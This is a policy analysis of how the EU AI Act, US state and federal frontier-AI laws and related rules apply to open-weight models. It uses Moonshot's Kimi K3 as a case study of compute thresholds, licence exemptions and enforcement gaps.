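# How the law covers frontier AI models released with open weights, and where it does not

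## What open-weight frontier models are and how to tell whether a law covers them

An open-weight frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time that its developer has published as files for anyone to download, run and change. Many of the strongest recent ones come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. The most capable models of OpenAI and Anthropic are closed, which means they stay on servers the developer controls and customers use them through a website or a programming interface. Governments have been writing rules for advanced AI since about 2023, and some of the duties in those rules make sense only while the developer still runs the model. Anyone applying such a rule to a published model must therefore determine whether the rule covers the model and, if so, which of its duties can still apply.

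### Weights, data and training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with whatever a user types in. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means running enormous amounts of text through it and adjusting each number a little at a time until the output improves. Training accounts for most of a model's cost, and anyone who obtains the finished weights gets the result of that training without paying for it.

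Lawmakers often measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it used. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP. Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25, though it labels the second figure speculative. By those estimates, only GPT-5 exceeds the EU threshold, and Kimi K2.5, released almost six months later, used about an eleventh of the compute. Yet on Epoch's index of overall capability, which combines many benchmarks, Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 and GPT-5 scores 150.0.

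Releases differ in what accompanies the weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six language models, is fully open. Its developers published the final weights, 380 checkpoints (snapshots saved during training), 21.6 terabytes of training data, the training logs and the code for every step. An outsider with enough hardware could in principle repeat the work. Most well-known "open source" models come with far less. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the Beijing-linked developer Z.ai and the social enterprise Concordia AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that most of these models should be called only "open-weight", because their training data and training pipeline stay private. The label can matter in law, since a statute may reserve an exemption for models under a free and open-source licence, which lets anyone use, study, change and share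 the model. It matters less for risk, because the weights alone are enough to run a model and to retrain it.

Retraining of this kind is called fine-tuning. Someone who holds the weights continues the training on their own data, at a small fraction of the original cost, perhaps to improve the model in a language that its developer neglected. Anyone other than the original developer who does this is a modifier, and may publish the changed model. Distillation is a different technique, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. It requires only the other model's answers, so it also works on closed models. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* raised the possibility that Moonshot had used distillation, on the thin evidence that the model did better on popular benchmarks than on independent tests of cyber and mathematical skill. Part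 of a distilled model's ability comes from the computation used to train the other model, which a count of the distilled model's own training run may miss.

### What publication changes

The developer of a closed model can monitor requests as they arrive, screen them with classifiers (programs that flag or block dangerous ones), ban users, fix weaknesses and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes these controls as permanently lost once the weights are released. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, says open weights have "no undo button". A developer can always open a closed model later, but nobody can recall copies that strangers have already downloaded and passed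 on.

The developer of an open-weight model also cannot see who runs a copy or for what purpose, or trace a particular misuse to its source. If the developer fixes a flaw, the corrected version helps only those who choose to install it, whereas the operator of a closed model can fix a flaw for every customer at once.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Classifiers and monitoring are part of the service around the model, so a person who downloads the weights does not get them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights themselves, so that safeguard is included in the download, but fine-tuning can often undo it. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken it unintentionally.

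How many people can exploit this depends on the size of the model. The largest open models need expensive hardware to run and more to fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues conclude that the misuse risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. That is reasonable for people who want to strip out safeguards privately. It is less reassuring about access in general, because hosts (companies that store weights for download or run a model for customers) let people use large open models and charge by the word. However, a host can monitor and ban its customers much as a closed developer can, so it is a party the law can regulate.

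Publishing weights has benefits that lawmakers may want to protect. AISI mentions that users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model, and build on it without a provider being able to alter or discontinue it. It adds that some safety research is impossible without the weights. Defenders also use open models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model-sharing site Hugging Face used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the 2026 breach by OpenAI's systems.

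### How near the frontier open models stand

Open models are months behind the frontier, and the exact gap depends on the test. If they were years behind, rules on frontier AI could mostly ignore them.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since the leading model was no better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index. Epoch used a generous test, counting an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5% of the statistical resamplings of the scores. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

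Epoch thinks its figure may understate the true gap, for two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. Closed laboratories also sometimes hold back their best models, which keeps those models out of the index. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often reach open models through third-party hosts, whose copies may perform worse than the originals.

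AISI measured only cyber skill. It gave the models 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, and a simulated attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the network attack, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI's headline figure is therefore a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The other open model in the test, DeepSeek V4-Pro, fits that range less well. It trailed by five months on the short tasks, but in the network attack it did worse than a model seven months older that had not been at the cyber frontier even when new.

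AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they may be slightly better than they looked. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from the result. The result cannot show whether open models will repeat the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Other measurements put the lag toward the longer end. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, a lag of about six months. GLM-5.2 also scored well below Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test, although Z.ai had advertised it as better at coding than the later Opus 4.7. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber lag at six to seven months as of October 2026, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. Epoch's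 and AISI's cyber figures come from different tests, so they do not show that the gap has widened again.

A model months behind the frontier can still be capable enough to do harm. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had built working one-click attacks for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but not yet delivered to users.

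### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a good test case for the law because it is very large and ambiguous in almost every other respect. The company opened it to customers on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active at once because the model uses only 16 of its 896 specialised sub-networks for each fragment of text. Some press accounts, such as The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, put the active number at about 50 billion. The model card is the better authority. The difference matters because estimates of training compute normally scale with the active weights, so the lower figure would roughly halve them.

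By Moonshot's own account K3 is close to the best closed models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, the card lists 88.3 for K3, 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Cyberattack is another matter. CAISI (2026) and AISI tested K3 jointly, before the weights came out, and placed it significantly below the frontier:

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable models |
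|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attack, average step reached (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Full control of the target, browser-engine flaws (of 41) | 0 | not stated | 20 on average |

K3 did complete the network attack in one of ten attempts, so CAISI considers it able to attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone has given it a foothold. The network had no active defenders, and the two institutes call the results preliminary. They switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which remain on in the public versions, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap between K3 and its closed rivals would therefore be smaller for an ordinary user than the table suggests.

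Much of the argument about releases like this one depends on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. K3 is clearly stronger at cyberattack than GLM-5.2, the closest comparable model that people could already download.

Kimi K3's terms of release are also hard to classify. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a note written on the day of publication, the software developer Willison (2026) records a 1.56-terabyte download under a custom licence. A company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its group takes in more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months. Under Moonshot's licence for the earlier Kimi K2, large commercial users only had to display the model's name. Willison credits the company with avoiding the words "open source", but Moonshot AI's product page, *Kimi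 K3*, uses them. The training data remain private, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. Whether such a release counts as open source under the EU's exemption depends on the licence terms, not on what the company calls it.

### Five questions for judging coverage

In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues reviewed the rules of the EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and concluded that frameworks addressing both advanced capability and open-weight distribution "remain a niche". They described the EU AI Act as one of the most comprehensive frameworks. In the United States, President Trump had rescinded the executive order that set reporting requirements for advanced developers, leaving only voluntary guidance at the federal level. The UK had no targeted framework. The review was a short narrative survey that did not count laws, and American states have legislated since, so it describes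 only mid-2025. Some of the gap remained a year later. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the White House's new voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk did not so far cover open models.

The survey also shows that calling a model "covered" is too imprecise, because a law can apply to a model yet have little to do with the reason for worrying about it. For example, China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with dangerous capabilities. No statute provides a general test of coverage, so this report uses its own five questions, listed below. They are in order because if the answer to the first is "no", the rest don't matter.

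1. Is the model in scope? Laws draw the line by training compute, by capability, by where someone offers the model, or by the developer's revenue, as US state laws do for a "large frontier developer". K3 could pass one of these tests and fail another.

2. Does openness remove duties? A lawmaker may excuse open releases from some obligations. The reader then has to check what the exemption requires of the licence, and whether it still holds for the most capable models.

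3. Can the remaining duties be performed on published weights? A developer can test a model and document it before release. It cannot withdraw the copies afterwards. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models acknowledges part of the difficulty and, as Özcan and colleagues read it, steers open-weight developers toward safeguards before release and clear warnings to downstream users.

4. Does someone stay responsible for copies? By the day the weights came out, Willison could already count seven providers offering K3 through a single marketplace, and anyone with the hardware may fine-tune it and publish the result. A law that binds only the original developer has nothing to ask of these hosts and modifiers.

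5. Can the rule be enforced? An authority needs a party that it can identify and reach, and a sanction that would still change something after release. Private terms have already run into this problem: Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, and Chinese military researchers allegedly used them all the same.

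## Whether a model or its developer is large enough to be covered

Under most laws on advanced AI, whether a model is covered depends on the computation used to train it, the size of the company that developed it, or both. The main compute threshold in the United States is ten times the EU's. Kimi K3's training compute probably falls between the two.

### The entry tests

| Law or bill | Test of the model | Test of the company |
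|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | Above 10^23 FLOP and able to generate language (guideline) | None |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can designate models below that | None |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 FLOP | Annual revenue over $500 million, for the "large" tier only |
| FRONTIER Act (US federal bill) | Above 10^26 FLOP | None for the basic tier. "Large": revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending. "Very large": above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
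| Great American AI Act (US discussion draft) | Above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $50 million, even for the basic tier |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, set by decree | None in the compute test |

Developers of models above the lower EU threshold have light duties on documentation and copyright, and heavier duties apply only if the model poses systemic risk. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Cravath lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, notes that a developer whose model is above the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk may argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission may also apply the heavier duties to a model trained with less compute if its capabilities are comparable.

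The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP goes back to President Biden's 2023 executive order. Under the state laws, any company that trains a model above that threshold is a "frontier developer" with some duties, and the $500 million revenue test only decides whether it is also a "large" one with more. A laboratory with little income that trained a large enough model would therefore be covered, but with lighter duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes these two tiers, and Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn read California's law the same way. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, incorrectly treats $500 million in revenue as a condition of being covered at all. Illinois's SB 315 also has the two-tier structure.

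Older accounts of New York's RAISE Act can also be misleading. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a version that set a training-cost threshold of $100 million and also covered models distilled from larger ones. According to CSIS, the final text dropped the reference to distillation and adopted California's criteria.

The FRONTIER Act figures come from a *Section-by-Section Summary* by the office of Rep. Trahan, the bill's sponsor. A developer's revenue and spending include those of affiliated companies over the preceding 36 months. An official in the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by rule. The summary mentions no power to lower them, so Congress would presumably have to act again if much smaller training runs began to produce dangerous models.

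Few models pass the American test. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI's list had three models above 10^26 FLOP (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU's presumption would apply to both groups.

### Estimating Kimi K3's training compute

When a developer does not publish a model's training compute, outsiders usually estimate it with the formula C = 6ND. C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights active for each token (a token is a fragment of text), and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per active weight for each token: one multiplication and one addition when the model processes the token, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the weights.

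Moonshot published both inputs for K3's predecessor. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report by the company's Kimi Team, gives 32 billion active weights and 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

K2 was therefore at about a third of the EU threshold. For K3, the number of active weights is settled. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, an analysis on Substack, gives 104.2 billion, which agrees with the model card and not with the 50 billion in some press accounts. Moonshot's launch announcement states neither a token count nor a compute total, so the best an outsider can do is to ask how many tokens K3 would have needed to reach each line. The same calculation works for other open models:

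| Model | Active weights | Tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP | Tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 104.2 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |
| Kimi K3, using the press figure | 50 billion | 33 trillion | 333 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 340 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 52 trillion | 521 trillion |
| K2-Horizon, largest version | 23 billion | 72 trillion | 725 trillion |

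If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as K2, training took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% short of the EU line. Moonshot probably used more tokens. Epoch estimates that the intermediate model, Kimi K2.5, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which corresponds to about 30 trillion tokens if it kept K2's 32 billion active weights. With 30 trillion tokens, K3 would have taken 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the EU line. The press figure would have given 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the line.

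The American threshold is much higher. K3 would have needed ten times as many training tokens as K2 to reach it, and Moonshot has announced nothing that suggests a training run of that size. The EU's presumption therefore probably applies to K3, and the California and New York laws probably do not, though only Moonshot's own figures could confirm this.

The token count is the largest source of error, but the formula also leaves out some computation. It ignores the work of comparing tokens with one another, which is minor in short documents and grows with their length. This matters less for K3 because 69 of its 93 layers use a form of attention whose compute per token stays constant, as *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains. More seriously, the formula omits everything after the main training run. Moonshot trained nine separate "teacher" models and distilled them into one,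 and it created 51.2 million simulated computer environments for practice and testing. Nobody outside the company can convert that work into FLOP. These omissions all make the true total higher than the estimate, so 6ND is better treated as a minimum. When the estimate is within a few per cent of a threshold, as it would be for K3 with K2's token count, it is not enough to determine which side the model is on.

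### How capable open models stay under the line

*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that K3 ranked fourth of 580 models on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Yet K3 probably does not meet California's legal definition of a "frontier model", partly because of its sparse architecture.

A dense model uses every weight to process every token. K3 is sparse and uses only about one in 27 of its weights for each token. The idle weights add to what the model can store but not to the compute for that token. A dense model with K3's 2.78 trillion weights would cross the EU line after training on only 600 billion tokens. The largest version of *K2-Horizon* is less sparse than K3, using about one in 16 of its weights for each token, but it is a much smaller model. It uses 23 billion weights per token, fewer than all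 but one of the models its developers compared it with. They report that it ranks first or second among open-weight models on most tests of coding and tool use.

Efficiency gains have a similar effect. Moonshot AI claims that K3's design and training methods are about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. If that is right, a developer could now match K2's performance with roughly 40% of the compute. Developers can therefore build more capable models each year while staying below a fixed compute threshold, and a model that would have been above the threshold in one year may be below it two years later.

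Distillation can also keep a model below the threshold for coverage. New York's legislators first tried to address this by covering distilled models that cost at least $5 million to train. CSIS thinks they were reacting to DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model from January 2025, and that they dropped the clause because other techniques might produce small, powerful models without distillation. That is a fair objection to relying on the clause alone but a weaker reason to remove it, because distillation is in common use now and the other techniques were hypothetical.

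The EU Act counts the "cumulative" computation used for training, and the FRONTIER Act would count later substantial modifications as well as the original run, so further training after the main run is less of a legal loophole than it looks. Compliance is harder to check. A regulator who suspects that a developer has crossed a threshold needs the developer's records, and a foreign laboratory that publishes its weights and has no local office may have little reason to provide them. Some capability also comes from computation outside training, such as letting the model reason for longer when someone uses it.

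Low revenue can separately exempt a developer from some rules. A developer with an open model above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in revenue would have the basic duties under the state laws but not the heavier ones. If its revenue were $40 million, the Great American AI Act draft would not apply to it. Companies that give their weights away may well earn less from a model than companies that sell access to it, so a revenue test will tend to favour them even if lawmakers never considered open models.

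One pending state bill, Michigan's HB 4668, is meant to cover cheaper models. It would apply to a developer that spent over $5 million on computing for a model and over $100 million on all its models in the previous twelve months. The second figure is meant to include the experiments that precede a cheap final run. CSIS expects that the legislature may drop this part, as New York did with its own version.

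### A biology model outside the EU definition

Only general-purpose models can be in the EU's systemic-risk class, so a specialised model can fall outside it however dangerous it is. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines one example, ESM3, a family of models that work with proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest, so users can design proteins that do not exist in nature. Anyone can download the smallest version, with 1.4 billion weights. The 7-billion and 98-billion versions are available only through the developer's servers, with safety filtering.

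Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They based these judgements on the model's documentation and did no experiments. They also cite researchers who think that such biological tools add little to real-world risk. Their work shows that the concern is plausible but does not measure the risk, and an assessment duty is supposed to investigate plausible concerns.

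ESM3 could count as a general-purpose model under the text of the Act. The Act defines such a model by its "significant generality" and ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, without saying whether many tasks within biology are enough. One recital (an explanatory paragraph in the preamble) suggests that a model with at least a billion weights, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count. The annex on designation also mentions biological sequences as a type of input. But the Commission's guidelines would probably exclude ESM3, because their indicative test requires a model to generate language and they give models of "physical systems" as an example of what falls outside. The guidelines are not binding and call for case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could still classify ESM3 as general-purpose and then designate it.

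The compute figure in this argument does not match the downloadable version's reported size and training data. Qureshi and colleagues report 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute for that version, ten times the guidelines' threshold of 10^23. But the 6ND formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 for the 1.4 billion weights and 771 billion tokens they report, which is 165 times less. The published figure fits the 98-billion-weight version far better, since the formula gives 4.5 × 10^23 for it, and more if the training went through the data several times. The downloadable version therefore seems to fail the compute test as well as the language test.

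Qureshi and colleagues suggest, among other changes, removing the language requirement from the guidelines. On the corrected numbers, that would help to cover the large version of ESM3, which is closed and already filtered, but the open version would remain below the compute threshold. A lower threshold for biological models might not be enough either. Biden's executive order, since rescinded, set one at 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and the open version is below that too. Designation by the Commission would deal with the open version more directly, as would Qureshi and colleagues' proposal to amend the Act so that a model can be designated without first counting as general-purpose.

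### Compute, capability or company size

Compute remains popular with lawmakers because a developer knows roughly how large a training run will be before starting it, and can work out whether the law will apply. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn accept the need for a clear line, and warn that a qualitative test with many parts would discourage innovation. But they argue that compute measures the wrong thing. A compute threshold will miss some dangerous models and cover some harmless ones, and developers may stop training early to stay below it, even where more training would have made the model safer. California's law requires the state's technology department to review the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027.

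A capability test is closer to what lawmakers are worried about, but somebody has to decide which capabilities count and how much of each is too much. A test of general ability would have covered K3, while a test of cyberattack ability might not have, because American and British government testers placed it well behind the best closed models in that area. The EU's power to designate a model is a kind of capability test. It can work after a closed model is released, because the developer can still change the service, but thousands of people may already have an open model's weights by the time it is designated. A capability trigger for open releases is therefore only useful if testing takes place before publication, as it did with K3.

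The third option is to regulate companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that a law on frontier AI should apply to developers that spend more than a certain amount, for example on AI research or computing, rather than to models with certain properties. It compares this with financial services and insurance, where products are risky and change quickly, and American law has long regulated the firm itself.

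They argue that a property of a single model is a poor guide to the whole system, because AI products increasingly combine several models with other software, and their abilities depend on that software and on the computing power used to run them. They also argue that any threshold based on models may soon be out of date. Critics of SB 1047, California's vetoed bill of 2024, pointed out that as computing became cheaper its 10^26 threshold would come to cover ordinary models, and updating such a threshold is difficult. They add that some risks, such as the theft of research secrets or an employee sabotaging internal safety systems, do not depend on any particular model. And since only five to ten American companies were working at the frontier when they wrote, a law aimed at large spenders could leave everyone else alone. They would keep rules on models and uses but give them less weight.

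This argument is strong for closed models, because the company that trains the model also runs it and can be supervised throughout. It is weaker for open weights, because once a developer has published a model, much of the risk comes from what other people do with the copies, and the developer's size has little bearing on that. A small laboratory that spent too little to be covered could publish a model months behind the frontier without having to test it first, whatever the model could do. A foreign laboratory might spend enough to be covered and still be hard to regulate, because the regulator would need reliable accounts from a company outside its jurisdiction. Spending is even harder for outsiders to estimate than training compute, because the weights reveal the model's size, which helps in estimating compute.

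A law that covers developers by size could require a very large company to assess the release of a small open model, which a compute threshold would usually miss. The American state laws reserve their heavier duties for developers that meet both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, so a developer that falls below either one avoids those duties. A law that applied when either threshold was met would cover a large company's small model and a small company's large one. It would still miss a capable model that a small company trained with little compute, unless it added a test of capability.

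## What the EU AI Act requires when the weights are published

Under the EU AI Act, developers have fewer duties if they publish their weights under a free and open-source licence, unless the model carries systemic risk. Kimi K3 probably exceeds the compute threshold for systemic risk, and if it does, Moonshot must meet the full set of duties whatever its licence permits. The licence would matter if K3's training compute were just under the threshold, which is possible under some of the estimates. It also matters for the much larger number of open models that are clearly below the threshold.

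A developer can be subject to the Act without charging for its model or having an office in Europe. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU as placing it on the market. The company that developed and uploaded the model, rather than the repository's owner, is then the "provider" that must meet the Act's obligations. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

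### Open-source AI systems

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, prohibited by Article 5, or subject to the transparency duties in Article 50. The exemption can cover an open-source tool that a programmer builds around a model and gives away, but it does not cover Moonshot's release of K3's weights, which on their own are a model.

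The exceptions cover most of the systems a regulator would worry about. A prohibited system stays prohibited whatever its licence, while the rules for a high-risk one depend on whether someone places it on the market or puts it into service in the EU (Hartnett, *State of Open*, 2024). The high-risk duties have not started yet, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 50 already applies, so an open-source chatbot must tell people they are dealing with an AI, and an open-source image generator must mark its output in a machine-readable way.

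A prohibition that took effect on 2 December 2026 is harder to apply to open releases. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. As William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains, a provider breaks the rule if the system is intended to produce such output, or if the output is foreseeable and reproducible "without significant technical modification" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. It is unclear whether fine-tuning away a model's refusals would count as a significant modification. If it does not, the provider of an open image generator would need safeguards that survive fine-tuning. The recitals' examples of safeguards include output filters and abuse detection, which someone running a private copy can leave out, and cleaning the training data, which is probably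 harder to undo. The prohibition is part of Article 5, and breaches can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

### What the exemption for models removes

General-purpose models have their own exemption, in Articles 53(2) and 54(6). It applies only to some of the provider's duties:

| Duty | No qualifying licence | Qualifying licence | Systemic risk, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, for authorities on request (Art. 53(1)(a)) | Yes | No | Yes |
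| Information for companies that build on the model (Art. 53(1)(b)) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law (Art. 53(1)(c)) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content (Art. 53(1)(d)) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is foreign (Art. 54) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission (Art. 52) | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and security (Art. 55) | No | No | Yes |

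Early summaries can make the exemption look narrower than it is. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), for example, says the exemption applies to only two obligations, meaning the two on documentation. A separate article also waives the requirement to appoint an EU representative. This waiver may be the most valuable of the three for a foreign laboratory, since the Commission then has no one inside the EU to contact about the model.

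A model that was on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, EUbusiness notes. This grace period covers Kimi K2, released in July 2025, but not K3, which came out a year later.

### Which licences qualify

The Act does not define "free and open-source", as Orrick pointed out in 2024. The European Commission defined the term in its 2025 guidelines, which require a licence to grant the rights to obtain the model, use it, modify it, and pass it on in original or modified form. If the licence omits any of these rights, the exemption does not apply.

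Developers can attach some conditions and keep the exemption. They can require credit and require anyone who redistributes the model to use the same or comparable terms. They can check users' identities before a download for safety reasons, provided the checks do not discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. They can also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and based on objective criteria. A frontier developer could therefore prohibit the use of its model in cyberattacks, although the licence would not physically prevent that use.

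The guidelines give four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to research or non-commercial use;
- a ban on distributing the model or its components;
- a restriction that starts at a certain scale, such as an extra licence above a number of monthly users;
- a requirement to obtain a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

A developer also loses the exemption if it charges for the model, and the Commission interprets charging broadly. Charging includes dual licensing, in which academics use the model free but commercial or large-scale users pay. It also includes making people buy support before they can get access, and offering the model only on the developer's own website with paid access or advertising. Collecting users' personal data as a condition of access counts too, unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing commercially.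 A developer could therefore lose the exemption by adding people who fill in a required download form to a marketing list. Optional paid services are allowed as long as the model remains freely usable without them.

The last condition is that the developer publishes the model's weights, architecture and usage information. The usage information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what someone needs to build it into a product. The developer does not have to publish its training data or training code.

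### Kimi K3's licence

Most of K3's licence is as permissive as ordinary open-source software licences. Moonshot AI lets anyone use, copy, modify, fine-tune, distribute and sell the model free of charge. The difficulty is that companies with more than $20 million in revenue need a separate agreement to offer "Model as a Service", which the licence defines as giving third parties access to the model with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data.

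The clause covers more than hosting. A company that qualifies as a large host needs the agreement before using K3 for any commercial purpose, so a cloud company would also need one to put K3 in its own office software. Purely internal use is exempt, as is use through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners.

| Condition in the guidelines | K3's licence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can obtain the model freely | Free download | Passes |
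| Anyone can modify it | Yes, but large hosts need an agreement for commercial use of modified versions | Fails for large hosts |
| No separate licence for specific commercial uses | Large hosts need a separate agreement | Fails |
| No restriction triggered by scale | Agreement required above $20 million in revenue | Fails |
| Only attribution and similar conditions | Very large products must display "Kimi K3" | Probably passes |
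| No payment for use | Terms of the separate agreement are not public | Probably fails |

Under the Commission's interpretation, K3's licence almost certainly does not qualify as free and open-source. The exception for safety restrictions would not apply, because the clause depends on a company's revenue and line of business and is unrelated to dangerous uses.

The licence requires an agreement but sets no price, so evidence on the payment condition has to come from elsewhere. Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*, citing Reuters, reports that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, asking for up to 30% of their revenue from K3 services. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* says smaller cloud platforms have reportedly signed similar deals. If large hosts must share revenue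 to use K3, Moonshot's approach closely resembles the guidelines' example of a model that is free until use passes a certain scale.

Moonshot could reply that the restriction applies to almost no one, since a university, a manufacturer or a small host can download K3 and use it without asking. It could add that the Act requires a licence that "allows for" use and distribution, but does not state that the terms must be identical for every company. A court might accept these arguments. But few users have the hardware to run K3 themselves, so most depend on cloud platforms that resell models. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because nearly all of those platforms already exceed it. A licence that restricts the main way people get a model is hard to describe as letting everyone use it freely.

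Kimi K2's licence required large commercial users only to display the model's name. The guidelines allow such attribution requirements, although a critic could object that this one applies only to users above a certain scale. K2 was also well below the compute threshold for systemic risk. Moonshot therefore probably had the exemption for K2 and gave it up for K3 when it decided to seek agreements with hosts.

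If K3's training compute was below 10^25 FLOP, failing the licence test would mean that Moonshot also had to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, and appoint an EU representative. It has already published much of what those companies need. The technical documentation would be more useful to a regulator, because Annex XI of the Act requires it to include the amount of computation used for training. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could then ask for that figure, which outsiders have been trying to estimate.

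### The duties for models with systemic risk

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the 10^25 threshold for training compute, or of learning that it will. Since developers plan large training runs in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before training starts, and to keep monitoring compute during training if the estimate is below the threshold. The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer calculated it. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can fine it and classify the model anyway.

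A developer that contests the classification bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The developer cannot rely on safeguards, because a model with safeguards still has the underlying risk. An argument about capability is more promising, because the Act reserves the class for models whose capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission accepts that this level will rise over time.

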